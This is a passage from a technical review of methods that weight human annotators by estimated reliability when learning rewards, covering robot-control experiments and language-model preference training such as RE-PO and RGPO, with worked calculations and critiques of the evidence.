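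Removing the confidence weights reduced the score from about 950 to about 550 in an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. This is surprising at first, because a noisy annotator with a trust near zero already has little influence. The weights also depend only on the size of the trust parameter, so an adversarial annotator that TTP has identified gets about the same weight as a reliable one.

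The explanation may lie in what happens after the model has learned most of the reliable labels. Take three reliable annotators for whom tanh α is 0.6 and a noisy one for whom it is 0.06. Dividing by the largest value gives normalised trusts of 1 and 0.1, and the confidence weights are 1.29 and 0.13. The pull of a label on the reward gap is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that gap:

| Label | Without confidence weights | With confidence weights |
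|---|---|---|
| Reliable, gap of 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Noisy, gap of 0 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Reliable, agrees with a gap of 5 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Noisy, contradicts a gap of 5 | 0.062 | 0.008 |

At the start of training, a noisy label has a tenth of the pull on the reward model that a reliable label has. A reliable label loses almost all its pull once the model agrees with it, but a noisy label that contradicts the model keeps pulling. This is because, when trust is low, even a large reward gap counts as only weak evidence against the label. Without confidence weights, the noisy label then pulls about nine times as hard as the reliable one, and the network could learn the noise over many passes through the same data. The confidence weights make the two pulls roughly equal.

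This account also fits the result for the correctness-channel model, the Crowd-BT formula that Hosseini and colleagues tried inside PEBBLE. It reached about 850 but later fell to about 700. The formula weakens noisy labels on clear pairs without extra weights. For an annotator with q = 0.55, equivalent to a trust of 0.1 near a tie, a label that contradicts a gap of 5 has a pull of only 0.0015. The model did better than signed trust without confidence weights but worse than the complete method, so TTP's advantage seems to depend at least as much on the weights as on the formula.

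The late decline is harder to explain. It may have happened because the correctness channel recovers slowly when the reward model is confident but wrong. The simulated annotators may also have put the correctness channel at a disadvantage, since they chose between trajectories using the signed-trust formula that TTP fits. If they had instead reversed a fixed share of their answers regardless of the reward gap, the data would have matched the correctness channel.

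### Evidence from other methods

Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated TTP's policy experiments, but other work provides evidence that learned annotator weights can improve an agent's behaviour. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses the spectral meta-learner, which estimates each annotator's reliability from how the annotators agree with one another. It then combines their answers into one label for each pair, and the reward model is trained on these combined labels.

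Weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators. The improvement was usually less than 4 percentage points, and was larger when the annotators differed more in reliability. Chhan and colleagues then trained agents using two crowds of 15. In one, weighting raised label accuracy by about 4 points, and agents trained on the weighted labels got more reward than agents trained on majority votes in all three tasks (Walker-Walk, Cheetah-Run and a four-legged walk). In the other, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and weighting made little difference to the agents' reward.

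A small improvement in labels can therefore matter for behaviour, perhaps because it recurs in every round of training. But each average covers only six of ten runs, because Chhan and colleagues left out the two best and the two worst. Their method also needs every annotator to label every pair, so it couldn't run on TTP's separate sets of pairs. For the same total number of labels, it would cover one fifteenth as many pairs as a method that uses one annotator per pair.

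Later work hasn't yet compared TTP with its rivals. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models and weights them according to the trajectory. It tests this method on fixed collections of labels, including crowdsourced ones, against a plain reward model, a larger transformer-based model, and a version of RIME adapted for fixed data, but not against TTP. On five robot-arm tasks, the adapted RIME had an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 62.7% for the plain reward model. RIME had far outperformed PEBBLE on similar tasks with randomly flipped labels, so success against artificial errors doesn't guarantee an advantage on other data.

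The same caution applies to TTP, which has no published results with human annotators. Its main policy tests use only four annotators, so each can supply many labels, and three are always reliable, which gives the initial vote a clear reliable majority. A crowdsourcing project might have hundreds of annotators who each label only a few pairs. In the crowd-ranking simulations, plain Bradley–Terry sometimes did better than learned reliability when data were that scarce. TTP's simulated annotators also keep the same β throughout training and for every kind of behaviour. A person might be good at judging walking but bad at judging falls, or might become careless after an hour, and a single trust parameter would have to average over these differences.

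## What if an annotator is reliable only some of the time?

A single trust parameter works well only if one value fits all of an annotator's labels. Suppose an annotator judges a walking robot purely by its speed. On easy pairs, where one robot strides and the other falls over, this gives the right answer 95% of the time. On hard pairs, where both robots stay upright but the faster one lurches, it gives the right answer only 20% of the time. If the true reward gap is 3 on every easy pair and 1 on every hard pair, the signed-trust model fits the easy labels with α = 0.98, which is almost fully reliable, and the hard labels with α = −1.39. If half the pairs are easy, the best single value is 0.48. It predicts that the annotator will be right on 81% of easy pairs and 62% of hard ones, when the actual rates are 95% and 20%.

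The hard pairs suffer most, because training follows labels on them that it should reverse. If a fully reliable annotator labels an equal number of hard pairs and TTP's confidence weights apply, the learned gap on those pairs settles at about 0.6 instead of 1. As with any annotator who doesn't fit the formula, the trust value also depends on the mix of pairs. If four fifths of the pairs are hard, the trust value falls to 0.05. The share of hard pairs could easily get that high during training, because an improving agent produces trajectories that are closer in quality.

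### Weak and intermittent reversal

Hosseini and colleagues also tested three reliable annotators alongside a milder adversarial one on artificial trajectories. This fourth annotator either opposed the true reward weakly but steadily (β = −0.5 or −0.25) or switched at random between reliable and adversarial behaviour. The table compares the trust that TTP learned with the value the signed-trust model should produce if a reliable annotator's trust is 1 and gaps are about 1.4, a typical size in these tests.

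| Fourth annotator | Expected trust | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|
| Always adversarial, β = −1 | −1 | Strongly negative |
| Always adversarial, β = −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative, but weaker |
| Always adversarial, β = −0.25 | −0.25 | Weaker still |
| Adversarial half the time | 0 | About zero |
| Adversarial a quarter of the time | 0.45 | Mildly positive |

The expected values follow from the trust update. With the reward held fixed, training moves α until the average of ΔR [σ(α ΔR) − P(ΔR)] is zero, where P(ΔR) is the share of the annotator's labels that favour A at reward gap ΔR. For the weak but steady adversary, P(ΔR) is σ(−0.5 ΔR), so α = −0.5 makes the bracketed term zero on every pair. An annotator who reverses a random share f of otherwise reliable labels produces the same probabilities as a mixed pool in which adversarial annotators supply a share f of the labels. At f = ½, P(ΔR) is 50%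 at every gap, so only α = 0 fits. At f = ¼, half of the reliable signal remains, so trust is positive.

Trust in the annotator who was adversarial a quarter of the time briefly went negative before settling above zero. It had to fall from its starting value of 1 to roughly half that, and it probably overshot, as trust also seems to do when it starts at a large random value.

With a zero start, TTP found the true reward in all 200 runs for every kind of fourth annotator. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a weaker adversary has less influence on the first vote, and one who reverses only a quarter of the labels helps that vote on balance.

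An annotator who reverses half of their labels at random is noisy, so zero trust is right. If the reversals follow a pattern, zero trust wastes usable information. For example, an annotator whose interface swapped the clips every afternoon would also get zero trust, although the time of day determines exactly which labels to reverse. For the annotator who judges by speed, which labels to reverse depends on the difficulty of the pair.

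### Trust that depends on the comparison

Researchers on classification had already modelled annotators whose accuracy varies with the item. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* estimates the true labels together with each annotator's varying expertise, on the assumption that annotators may know about different parts of the data. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning. They replaced the constant β with a function of the two trajectories:

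P(k prefers A) = σ(β_k(A, B) ΔR*), with β_k(A, B) = exp(−‖b([g(A), g(B)] − c_k)‖²).

The function g reduces a trajectory to the features that expertise depends on, c_k is the centre of annotator k's speciality, and b sets how quickly expertise declines with distance from that centre. At the centre, β is 1 and the annotator chooses correctly 88% of the time at a gap of 2. Where β is 0.1, the annotator chooses correctly only 55% of the time at the same gap. No annotator judges a pair well when its two trajectories come from different specialities.

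Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave PEBBLE four such simulated annotators. One version sent each pair to a random annotator, and another to the annotator with the highest β. They also varied whether the program chose pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, pairs with similar trajectories (to avoid mixing specialities), or pairs based on a combination of these criteria. The table shows average final returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

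| Annotator | Pairs | Balancing a pole on a cart | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Networks disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Networks disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar trajectories | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Combination | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the right specialist made a large difference on the walker. On the pole task, the improvement was only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The program also received every annotator's expertise function, which a real learner would have to estimate. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their early attempts suggested this estimation would be difficult.

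Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) learned a trust coefficient for each annotator that varies with the situation. According to Hosseini and colleagues, their method trains a neural reward together with a coefficient β_i(s) for annotator i in situation s. This coefficient multiplies the reward difference, as trust does in TTP. The method works on a fixed collection of labels for single decisions, not sequences of actions. The coefficients cannot be negative, and a trusted subset of the labels determines which saved version of the model to keep.

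Ruling out negative trust values removes the sign ambiguity, but then the method can only ignore the speed-minded annotator's labels on hard pairs, not reverse them. By Shannon's measure, a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits if the learner knows to reverse it, compared with 0.71 bits for one that is right 95% of the time. Setting trust to zero on the hard pairs would therefore discard about 28% of the information this annotator's labels could provide, which seems a modest loss in exchange for avoiding a reversed reward.

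### A separate reliability for every label

Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, went further and estimated a reliability for each label. Their method, Deep Crowd-BT, keeps Crowd-BT's correctness-channel formula but replaces the annotator's q_k with a value α_i for label i:

P(label i favours A) = α_i P_BT + (1 − α_i)(1 − P_BT).

P_BT is the reward model's Bradley–Terry prediction, based on the average reward per step. A small neural network calculates α_i from a learned vector representing the annotator, the other labels on the same pair and who gave them, and P_BT. The other labels help because agreement with a credible annotator is evidence that a label is right. P_BT helps because calling a tie is a worse mistake when one trajectory is far better.

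Training has two phases. In the first, the reward model learns from all labels as if they were correct, while the reliability network learns to output about 0.99 for everything. The second alternates between updating the reward model with the reliability network fixed and updating the reliability network with the reward model fixed. Like TTP's zero start, the first phase lets the majority set the direction of the reward. It probably also prevents another failure. A reliability network that sees the other labels on a pair could in principle predict the remaining one from them, leaving the reward model with nothing to learn from the labels.

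The tests used recorded play from four Atari games and 2,500 simulated annotators, who each labelled at most 20 pairs. Up to ten annotators judged each pair. On Seaquest and Enduro, agents trained on Deep Crowd-BT's rewards did better than agents trained with plain Bradley–Terry or a majority vote, and they learned faster on all four games.

However, each of these annotators had a fixed chance of being right, averaging 70%, whatever the pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining labels across annotators than for letting an annotator's reliability vary. It also provides little evidence about adversarial annotators. Mistakes were split evenly between the reversed label and a tie, so on pairs with a clear winner, fewer than 1% of annotators would have given the reversed label more often than the correct one. In TTP's experiments, only one annotator labels each pair, so the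 second input would be empty.

### What flexibility costs

Giving an annotator a separate trust value for each type of comparison leaves fewer labels to estimate each value. Suppose five annotators give 100 labels each, as they would with TTP's smallest budget on the two-legged walker, and each annotator has a separate trust value for each of ten types of comparison. That leaves ten labels for each of the 50 trust values. If every gap is 1.2 and the true order is known, a majority of ten labels gives the wrong sign about 4% of the time, so about two of the 50 signs would be wrong. With a single trust value per annotator, estimated from all 100 labels, the sign would almost never be wrong.

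If all annotators contradict themselves when comparing falls, they may be poor judges of falls, or the falls may be almost equally bad, and more labels won't necessarily show which. A constant trust parameter settles this by assuming that an annotator is equally sensitive to reward everywhere, but one that varies between comparisons can fit the labels either way. Allowing negative trust worsens this ambiguity, because the learner could then reverse both the reward among falls and everyone's trust on them without changing the rest of the model. Comparisons between falls and other behaviour would limit this, as would the shared reward network. Without these constraints, reliable annotators would need to outnumber adversarial ones on every kind of pair, not just overall.

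A compromise would give each annotator one overall trust parameter and allow small departures from it where the labels strongly support them. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work, so nobody has yet shown that such a method can flip an annotator's labels on one kind of pair and follow them on another while training an agent.

### Choosing whom to ask

If annotators differ, a program can also decide who should judge the next pair. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable annotator available isn't always the best choice. The program in that paper keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward. For each annotator, it calculates how accurate that distribution would be after each possible answer and averages over the answers. It then asks the annotator with the highest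 expected accuracy.

A less reliable annotator can be more informative about the size of a reward gap, because how often they make mistakes depends on that size. Someone who never errs chooses A whether it is slightly better or far better, while someone who errs more often on close pairs chooses A more often as the gap grows. The Fisher information about the gap ΔR in a label from an annotator with rationality β is β² σ(β ΔR)(1 − σ(β ΔR)). For a given gap, this is highest when β ΔR is about 2.4, where the annotator gets the pair right about 92% of the time. At a gap of 2, this means β = 1.2, and a label from that annotator contains about 20 times as much information about the gap as one from an annotator with β = 4. The size of the gap matters because an agent has to rank behaviours that nobody compared directly.

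Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 annotators with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants described by three features. Over 100 questions, their rule for choosing whom to ask learned the feature weights more accurately than always asking the most rational annotator, always asking one with β = 1, or choosing at random. The rule tended to start with highly rational annotators, who quickly settle which restaurant is better, and to move later to less rational ones to measure how much better it is.

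However, the simulation's setup favoured noisier annotators. With the ranges it used for weights and features, a typical reward gap was about 30, so even an annotator with β = 1 almost never made a mistake. The method also assumes that every β is known, positive and constant.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) also considered when to ask an annotator at all. At each step of their hidden utility bandit, an agent either takes an action and receives a reward it cannot see, or pays an annotator to compare two outcomes. A planning algorithm simulates possible futures and weighs the cost of asking against how much the answer might improve the agent's decisions.

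In one test, an agent recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. When the program picked the professor at random, the agent usually failed to identify the best conference. It earned more when it could choose the professor itself, probably almost entirely because it could avoid the two useless ones. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with β = 0.01 could sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, but it would take about 40,000 answers from that professor to measure a gap to within one point, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps.

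The paper also shows how to estimate β. If an annotator chooses the worse of two items with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β times the gap in reward between the items. If every annotator compares the same pair, the gap is the same for all of them, so these values give the ratios between their βs. The value is 2.0 for an annotator who picks the worse item 12% of the time and 1.0 for one who picks it 27% of the time, so the first is twice as rational. This method requires knowing which item is worse, because otherwise you can't tell a reliable annotator from an adversarial one.

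In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Freedman and colleagues call the procedure accurate, and it can tell those two annotators apart, but it is not accurate enough to compare annotators of similar quality. The planning algorithm also tracks beliefs over a small set of possible rewards, so it would need substantial changes to work with a neural reward model.

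Active selection can also make a mistaken trust estimate last longer. If the program rarely asks an annotator with a low trust estimate, it collects few labels that could correct that estimate. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to ask some groups of people too seldom. For TTP, a sensible rule would be to choose annotators by the absolute value of their trust parameter and still send everyone else an occasional question.

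In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) chose which actions to ask about rather than which annotators to ask. They extended the approach that Yamagata and colleagues had tried on Pac-Man, in which annotators mark single actions as right or wrong. After each episode, the program selects for feedback the actions whose quality is most uncertain, given both the marks and the rewards from the environment. In preliminary tests, agents learned faster on most tasks and beat the baselines at controlling blood glucose in a simulator for type 1 diabetes.

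### Annotators with a stake in the result

All of these methods assume that an annotator's reliability does not depend on how the labels will be used. But an annotator who cares what the agent learns may choose labels for their effect on training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) analyses this case. Each annotator has a separate reward function, and the aim is to train the policy with the highest average reward across annotators. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

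Two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are provably not strategyproof. With one of them, a single self-interested annotator can, in the worst case, reduce the average reward almost to zero, even when labels are plentiful and there is a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward.

Requiring strategyproofness can also reduce the average reward. With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case (a quarter with four annotators), however many labels it uses. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and choosing between two fixed options fails when both are bad.

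The limit can be relaxed if the available policies can adjust each feature of behaviour independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for this case that works in three steps:

1. It fits a separate linear reward to each annotator's labels and calculates a margin of error around it.
2. It takes the median across annotators for each feature's weight, allowing for those margins.
3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the medians.

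The median limits how much an annotator can gain by exaggerating. If five annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the median is 0.6, and it stays there if the last annotator claims 9 instead of 0.9. The average would rise from 0.58 to 2.2. Annotators still have some incentive to misreport because the fitted weights are uncertain, but the bound on what an annotator can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels each one gives, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

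This method needs enough labels from each annotator to learn a separate reward, whereas TTP combines everyone's labels to learn one. If all annotators share the same reward, the median method's protection against dishonest annotators is unnecessary, yet the proven bound on the method's error is k times larger than it would be for a single annotator with the same number of labels.

A fixed trust parameter assumes that an annotator's labels don't depend on how the program will use them. This is reasonable for a broken interface or a misread instruction, but less so for someone with an interest in the outcome, whose agreement on most pairs may not predict how they label the pairs they care about. Uneven reliability could matter even without any strategy. With a trust of 0.48 for the annotator who judges by speed, TTP follows labels that are wrong four times out of five. TTP's tests provide little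 evidence about the risk from strategic annotators, because every simulated annotator followed a fixed rule. It is also impossible to tell from the labels alone whether an annotator with an interest in the outcome is misreporting or honestly wants something different.

Another approach is to give annotators an incentive to label truthfully. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe Hao and Duan's method, which does this by adjusting annotators' weights over time, but assumes that annotators want to influence the estimated reward, not the final policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes that can elicit honest judgements even when nobody can check the right answer. One of these, output agreement, pays annotators when their answers match. It would require at least two annotators to judge the same pair, which TTP's experiments deliberately avoid.

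## Does weighting annotators help when training language models on human labels?

Weighting annotators probably helps somewhat, but nobody has isolated the effect. Two methods presented at conferences in 2026, RE-PO and RGPO, estimate each annotator's reliability when training a language model on preference labels, and both usually improve the model's answers. However, both help at least as much on data that don't record who gave each label, so the improvement may come from something other than telling reliable annotators from unreliable ones.

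Both methods can build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which bases an answer's reward on how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began.

### How RE-PO weighs a label

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine DPO with the correctness-channel model, in which annotator k reports the reward-consistent label with probability q_k. The result is essentially Crowd-BT with a language model in place of the list of scores. Let p be the probability that the language model currently gives to the reported preference. For each batch of labels, RE-PO takes three steps:

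1. It calculates the probability that each label is correct, w = p q_k / (p q_k + (1 − p)(1 − q_k)).
2. It trains the language model on the loss −[w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)], which divides the label between the two answers according to w.
3. It moves q_k towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. In the main experiments, q_k starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way each time.

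Suppose an annotator with q = 0.9 has four labels in a batch, and the model gives the reported preferences probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05. The values of w are 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.32, which average 0.78, so q falls from 0.90 to 0.89.

Whether training reverses a label depends on the annotator's q. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is p − w, and w is larger than p whenever q is above 0.5, so a label from such an annotator always pulls the model towards the reported answer, even when w is near zero. If q is below 0.5, the label always pushes the model towards the other answer. Cao and colleagues instead describe a label as flipped when w is near zero, because the second term of the loss then dominates.

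| Model's probability for the reported preference | Pull under plain DPO | Pull under RE-PO, q = 0.9 | Pull under RE-PO, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 towards it | 0.17 towards it | 0.30 away from it |
| 0.5 | 0.50 towards it | 0.40 towards it | 0.30 away from it |
| 0.05 | 0.95 towards it | 0.27 towards it | 0.04 away from it |

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a category number and nothing else. The preferred answer gave the right number, then invented further exercises and got some of them wrong. The rejected answer gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a w of 0.037, which seems reasonable. If q was still about 0.9, the label had roughly 3% of the influence it would have had under plain DPO.

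### What keeps the reward from coming out backwards

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO can recover an annotator's true reliability under ideal conditions. The model's probabilities must match the true preferences exactly, they must not all be 50%, and the updates must average over unlimited labels. Repeating the third step then brings q_k to its true value from any starting point between 0 and 1. This happens because, with p fixed, the log-likelihood of an annotator's labels is a strictly concave function of q_k that peaks at the true reliability, and the updates move q_k towards that peak. For an annotator who reverses 90% of their labels, q_k would converge to 0.1 even if it started at 0.9.

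The theorem assumes that the model already has the preferences that training is supposed to find. If the model's preferences were exactly reversed, the same argument would show that every q_k converges to one minus its true value. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust the wrong labels. They argue that their starting models, which other developers had already trained to follow instructions, judged answers well enough to avoid this.

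A competent starting model can help keep the reward from being learned with the wrong sign, but only if the loss depends on the model's initial preferences. DPO's loss doesn't, because it measures rewards relative to the starting model. Every reward gap is therefore zero at first, so p is 0.5 for every pair and w equals the initial q of 0.9. This makes the first step a vote with equal trust in every annotator, as in TTP. The same is true of IPO, a variant of DPO that Cao and colleagues also tested.

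Two other losses in their tests, SimPO and CPO, measure preferences by how likely the model is to write each answer. If the model already assigns higher likelihood to better answers, its preferences can oppose an adversarial majority's labels from the start. SimPO averages the log-likelihood over an answer's length. CPO sums it, so longer answers tend to score lower whatever their quality, and the model's initial preferences may partly favor shorter answers for that reason.

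RW-DPO, which gives every label its own weight, has the same ambiguity. Luo and colleagues resolve it by first training with ordinary DPO on the labels as reported, and their proof that the method finds the right reward requires this first fit to point in the correct direction. DPO-based methods are therefore protected mainly by the labels being right more often than wrong.

In a controlled test, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the true values. Cao and colleagues used a small language model, treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, and added errors to copies of a data set to simulate one or two annotators. With two annotators, the estimate for the one with unaltered labels stayed steady, while the other's fell as its errors increased. But each simulated annotator labelled a whole data set, far more than most people would label.

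### Similar gains with 227 annotators and with one

MultiPref is a better test of annotator weighting because it records which person gave each label. It contains 41,844 labels from 227 people, including domain experts, with four labels for each of 10,461 pairs of answers. Cao and colleagues trained two language models on it, giving each annotator a separate q.

A larger set of RE-PO experiments used data built from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts. These data had no annotator identities, so RE-PO treated every label as coming from one virtual annotator. The labels came from automated reward models that SimPO's developers had used to choose between answers. These experiments therefore test neither annotator weighting nor learning from human labels.

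The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training data | Language model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 | 3.0 |
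| | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 4.4 |
| UltraFeedback, one virtual annotator | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 |

The average gain was 3.7 points with annotator identities and 5.2 without them. With one virtual annotator, q is a single error rate for the whole data set, similar to the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, except that RE-PO learns it. Cao and colleagues justify this simplification by noting, correctly, that two annotators can be modelled as one with their average reliability, but doing so discards the information that annotator weighting is meant to use.

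Because the data sets differ, this comparison doesn't prove that annotator identities were useless on MultiPref. To find out, one could train on MultiPref with a single q for all annotators, or with the annotators' names shuffled. Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with plain DPO on that data set, so the gain could come entirely from reducing the influence of labels that contradict the model.

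RE-PO seems to improve training in general. On the UltraFeedback data, it raised the length-controlled win rate for all four losses and both language models, by 3.4 points on average. Label smoothing changed the average by only 0.1 points, although it beat RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

The size of the improvement is less certain. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 37%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the 3-point gain for Mistral on MultiPref could be partly luck. The 7-point gain on UltraFeedback is probably too high because it comes from the best of eight settings, judged on the same benchmark. The other seven averaged 31.3, a gain of 2.8 points over plain DPO.

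These scores also depend on the preferences of the language model used as the judge. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2025), automated judges don't account for disagreement between annotators, and features people disagree about, such as response style, strongly influence the results. Using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge instead gave similar gains on MultiPref (2.7 and 4.1 points), but the two judges may have similar preferences. Testing whether the trained model predicts held-out human labels would give more direct evidence about its reward. RW-DPO, for example, did well with an automated judge but ranked held-out pairs less accurately than DPO.

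### RGPO combines several labels for each pair

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training the language model. Their method, RGPO, works on pairs that several annotators have judged:

1. It applies Dawid and Skene's method with three possible answers (A is better, B is better, or the two are tied), so each annotator's table of error rates is three by three.
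2. It gives each pair the most probable answer as its label and discards pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.
3. It trains with DPO or a similar loss, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

The third step first reduces each annotator's table to a reliability score, the average chance of being right across the three possible true answers. Anyone who ignores the pair they are judging scores one third, whether they pick at random or always choose A. RGPO then ignores votes for a tie and calculates P, the share of the remaining reliability scores that belongs to annotators who chose A. The consistency of the pair is

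s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 when all the votes agree and 0 when they are evenly split. The training weight is ½(tanh s + 1) in the default version. With four equally reliable annotators, this gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous pair, 0.59 to a three-to-one vote and 0.50 to an even split. RGPO therefore discounts contested pairs but still lets them count for more than half as much as unanimous ones.

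RGPO needs several labels per pair. If each pair had only one label, as in TTP's robot experiments, RGPO would have no agreement between labels to estimate the tables from, and every pair with a preference would look perfectly consistent.

The method also treats adversarial annotators inconsistently. The first step can learn that an annotator reverses A and B, and use their vote for B as evidence for A. But an annotator who reverses every preference and recognises ties correctly gets a reliability score of one third, the same as a guesser. The consistency calculation also counts their vote for B as support for B. Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.8 choose A, and this adversarial annotator chooses B. The first step counts all four votes in favour of A, but the fourth vote lowers the pair's weight from 0.88 to 0.72.

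### Where RGPO's gains come from

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two language models and three losses (DPO, SimPO and IPO), using the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 data sets. The length-controlled win rate rose in all 12 combinations, by an average of 2.6 points on MultiPref and 4.2 on HelpSteer2. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts, rose in 10 of the 12. With Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6 to 38.3 and the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 46.6.

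The biggest gain was for Llama trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2. SimPO alone reduced the model's length-controlled win rate from 30.3 before training to 28.6, while SimPO with RGPO raised it to 40.3.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in a pair's list instead. They treated all the first labels as one annotator's, all the second labels as another's, and so on for six positions. Some positions had higher average ratings or larger differences between answers, so position may contain useful information even though it doesn't identify individuals. As with RE-PO, the average gain was larger on the data without annotator identities.

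RGPO's inferred labels seem to matter more than its consistency weights. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, removing the weights lowered the length-controlled win rate from 38.3 to 37.5. Replacing the inferred labels with equally weighted votes lowered it to 35.8, almost the same as plain DPO.

However, RGPO changes which pairs the model trains on as well as their labels. It classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for an ordinary vote. Ties are dropped, so training used 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. This 19% reduction accounts for the 19% fall in training time that Huang and colleagues attribute partly to cleaner data. Dropping contested pairs might also explain much of the improvement in the model's answers, even if the reliability estimates added little.

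Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter that removed labels annotators had marked as uncertain or as random guesses. The length-controlled win rate with this filter was only 36.1, but it removed just 4% of the labels, far fewer than RGPO did. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO, choosing those on which annotators were most evenly split, without estimating anyone's reliability.

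Discounting contested pairs more heavily didn't help. When the training weight was s, which gives evenly split pairs no weight, the win rate was 35.5, the same as plain DPO. Contested pairs may still contain useful information, or the smaller weights may have made the model learn too little overall. The experiments can't reliably distinguish effects this small. Six values of a weighting parameter gave win rates between 36.1 and 39.1 with no clear trend, and the published settings list a single random seed.

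### Mistakes that annotators share

Comparing annotators with one another can't correct a mistake that most of them make. If 60% of annotators prefer a long answer because they miss a factual error in it, both a majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method will tend to favour the wrong answer. Annotators who spot the error may also look less reliable because they disagree with the majority.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's reliability-aware preference learning models what annotators are able to judge. An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's label can be expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. Labels count for less where people are likely to be misled, so comparisons in which they can check the facts have more influence on how much the reward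 model values accuracy.

In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, this approach produced reward models that gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods. It requires some outside knowledge of when people make mistakes, because the labels alone may not reveal an error that nearly everyone makes. It could complement annotator weighting, since one annotator may be careless on every question while another is careful but can't check a medical claim.

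### What the data reveal about real annotators

MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per annotator, which should be enough to identify someone who reverses most of their answers. Suppose we know the correct answers. An annotator who is right 65% of the time has a negligible chance of getting most of 184 labels wrong, but the chance rises to almost one in ten with only ten labels. A few annotators with little data can therefore look adversarial by accident.

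This seems to have happened in RGPO's estimates. Most of MultiPref's annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, above the one third expected from guessing, and the mean was 0.65. A few scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attributed mainly to those annotators having labelled very few pairs.

RE-PO also estimated low reliability for a group of the same 227 people. Cao and colleagues interpret them as noisy annotators, but some of these low estimates may also be due to chance. The reliability estimate, q, mostly reflects recent labels because it moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. Even for an annotator with hundreds of labels, it is only about as precise as a simple average over 19 batches, many of which might contain just one label from that person.

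Neither team reports finding a human annotator who consistently reverses their preferences. The reversed labels in both the BoRaEM and TTP experiments came from artificial annotators. Human annotators who do this may well exist, since instructions are easy to misread, but there is no evidence yet that flipping a real annotator's labels has improved a language model.

Weighting may help little when no annotators are adversarial. Suppose the annotators' values of q are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. On close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to (2q − 1)², so perfect weights would help about as much as having 12% more labels with uniform weighting. In a 3R1A pool, they would help as much as having four times as many labels. An extra 12% of labels seems unlikely to raise a win rate by 3 or 4 points, which is another reason to suspect that much of the gain on MultiPref comes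 from discounting or removing doubtful pairs.

Progress also depends on what data developers release. Annotator weighting requires a persistent identifier for each person, which can be anonymous, but many public data sets omit it. RGPO also requires repeated judgements of the same pairs, which are even rarer.

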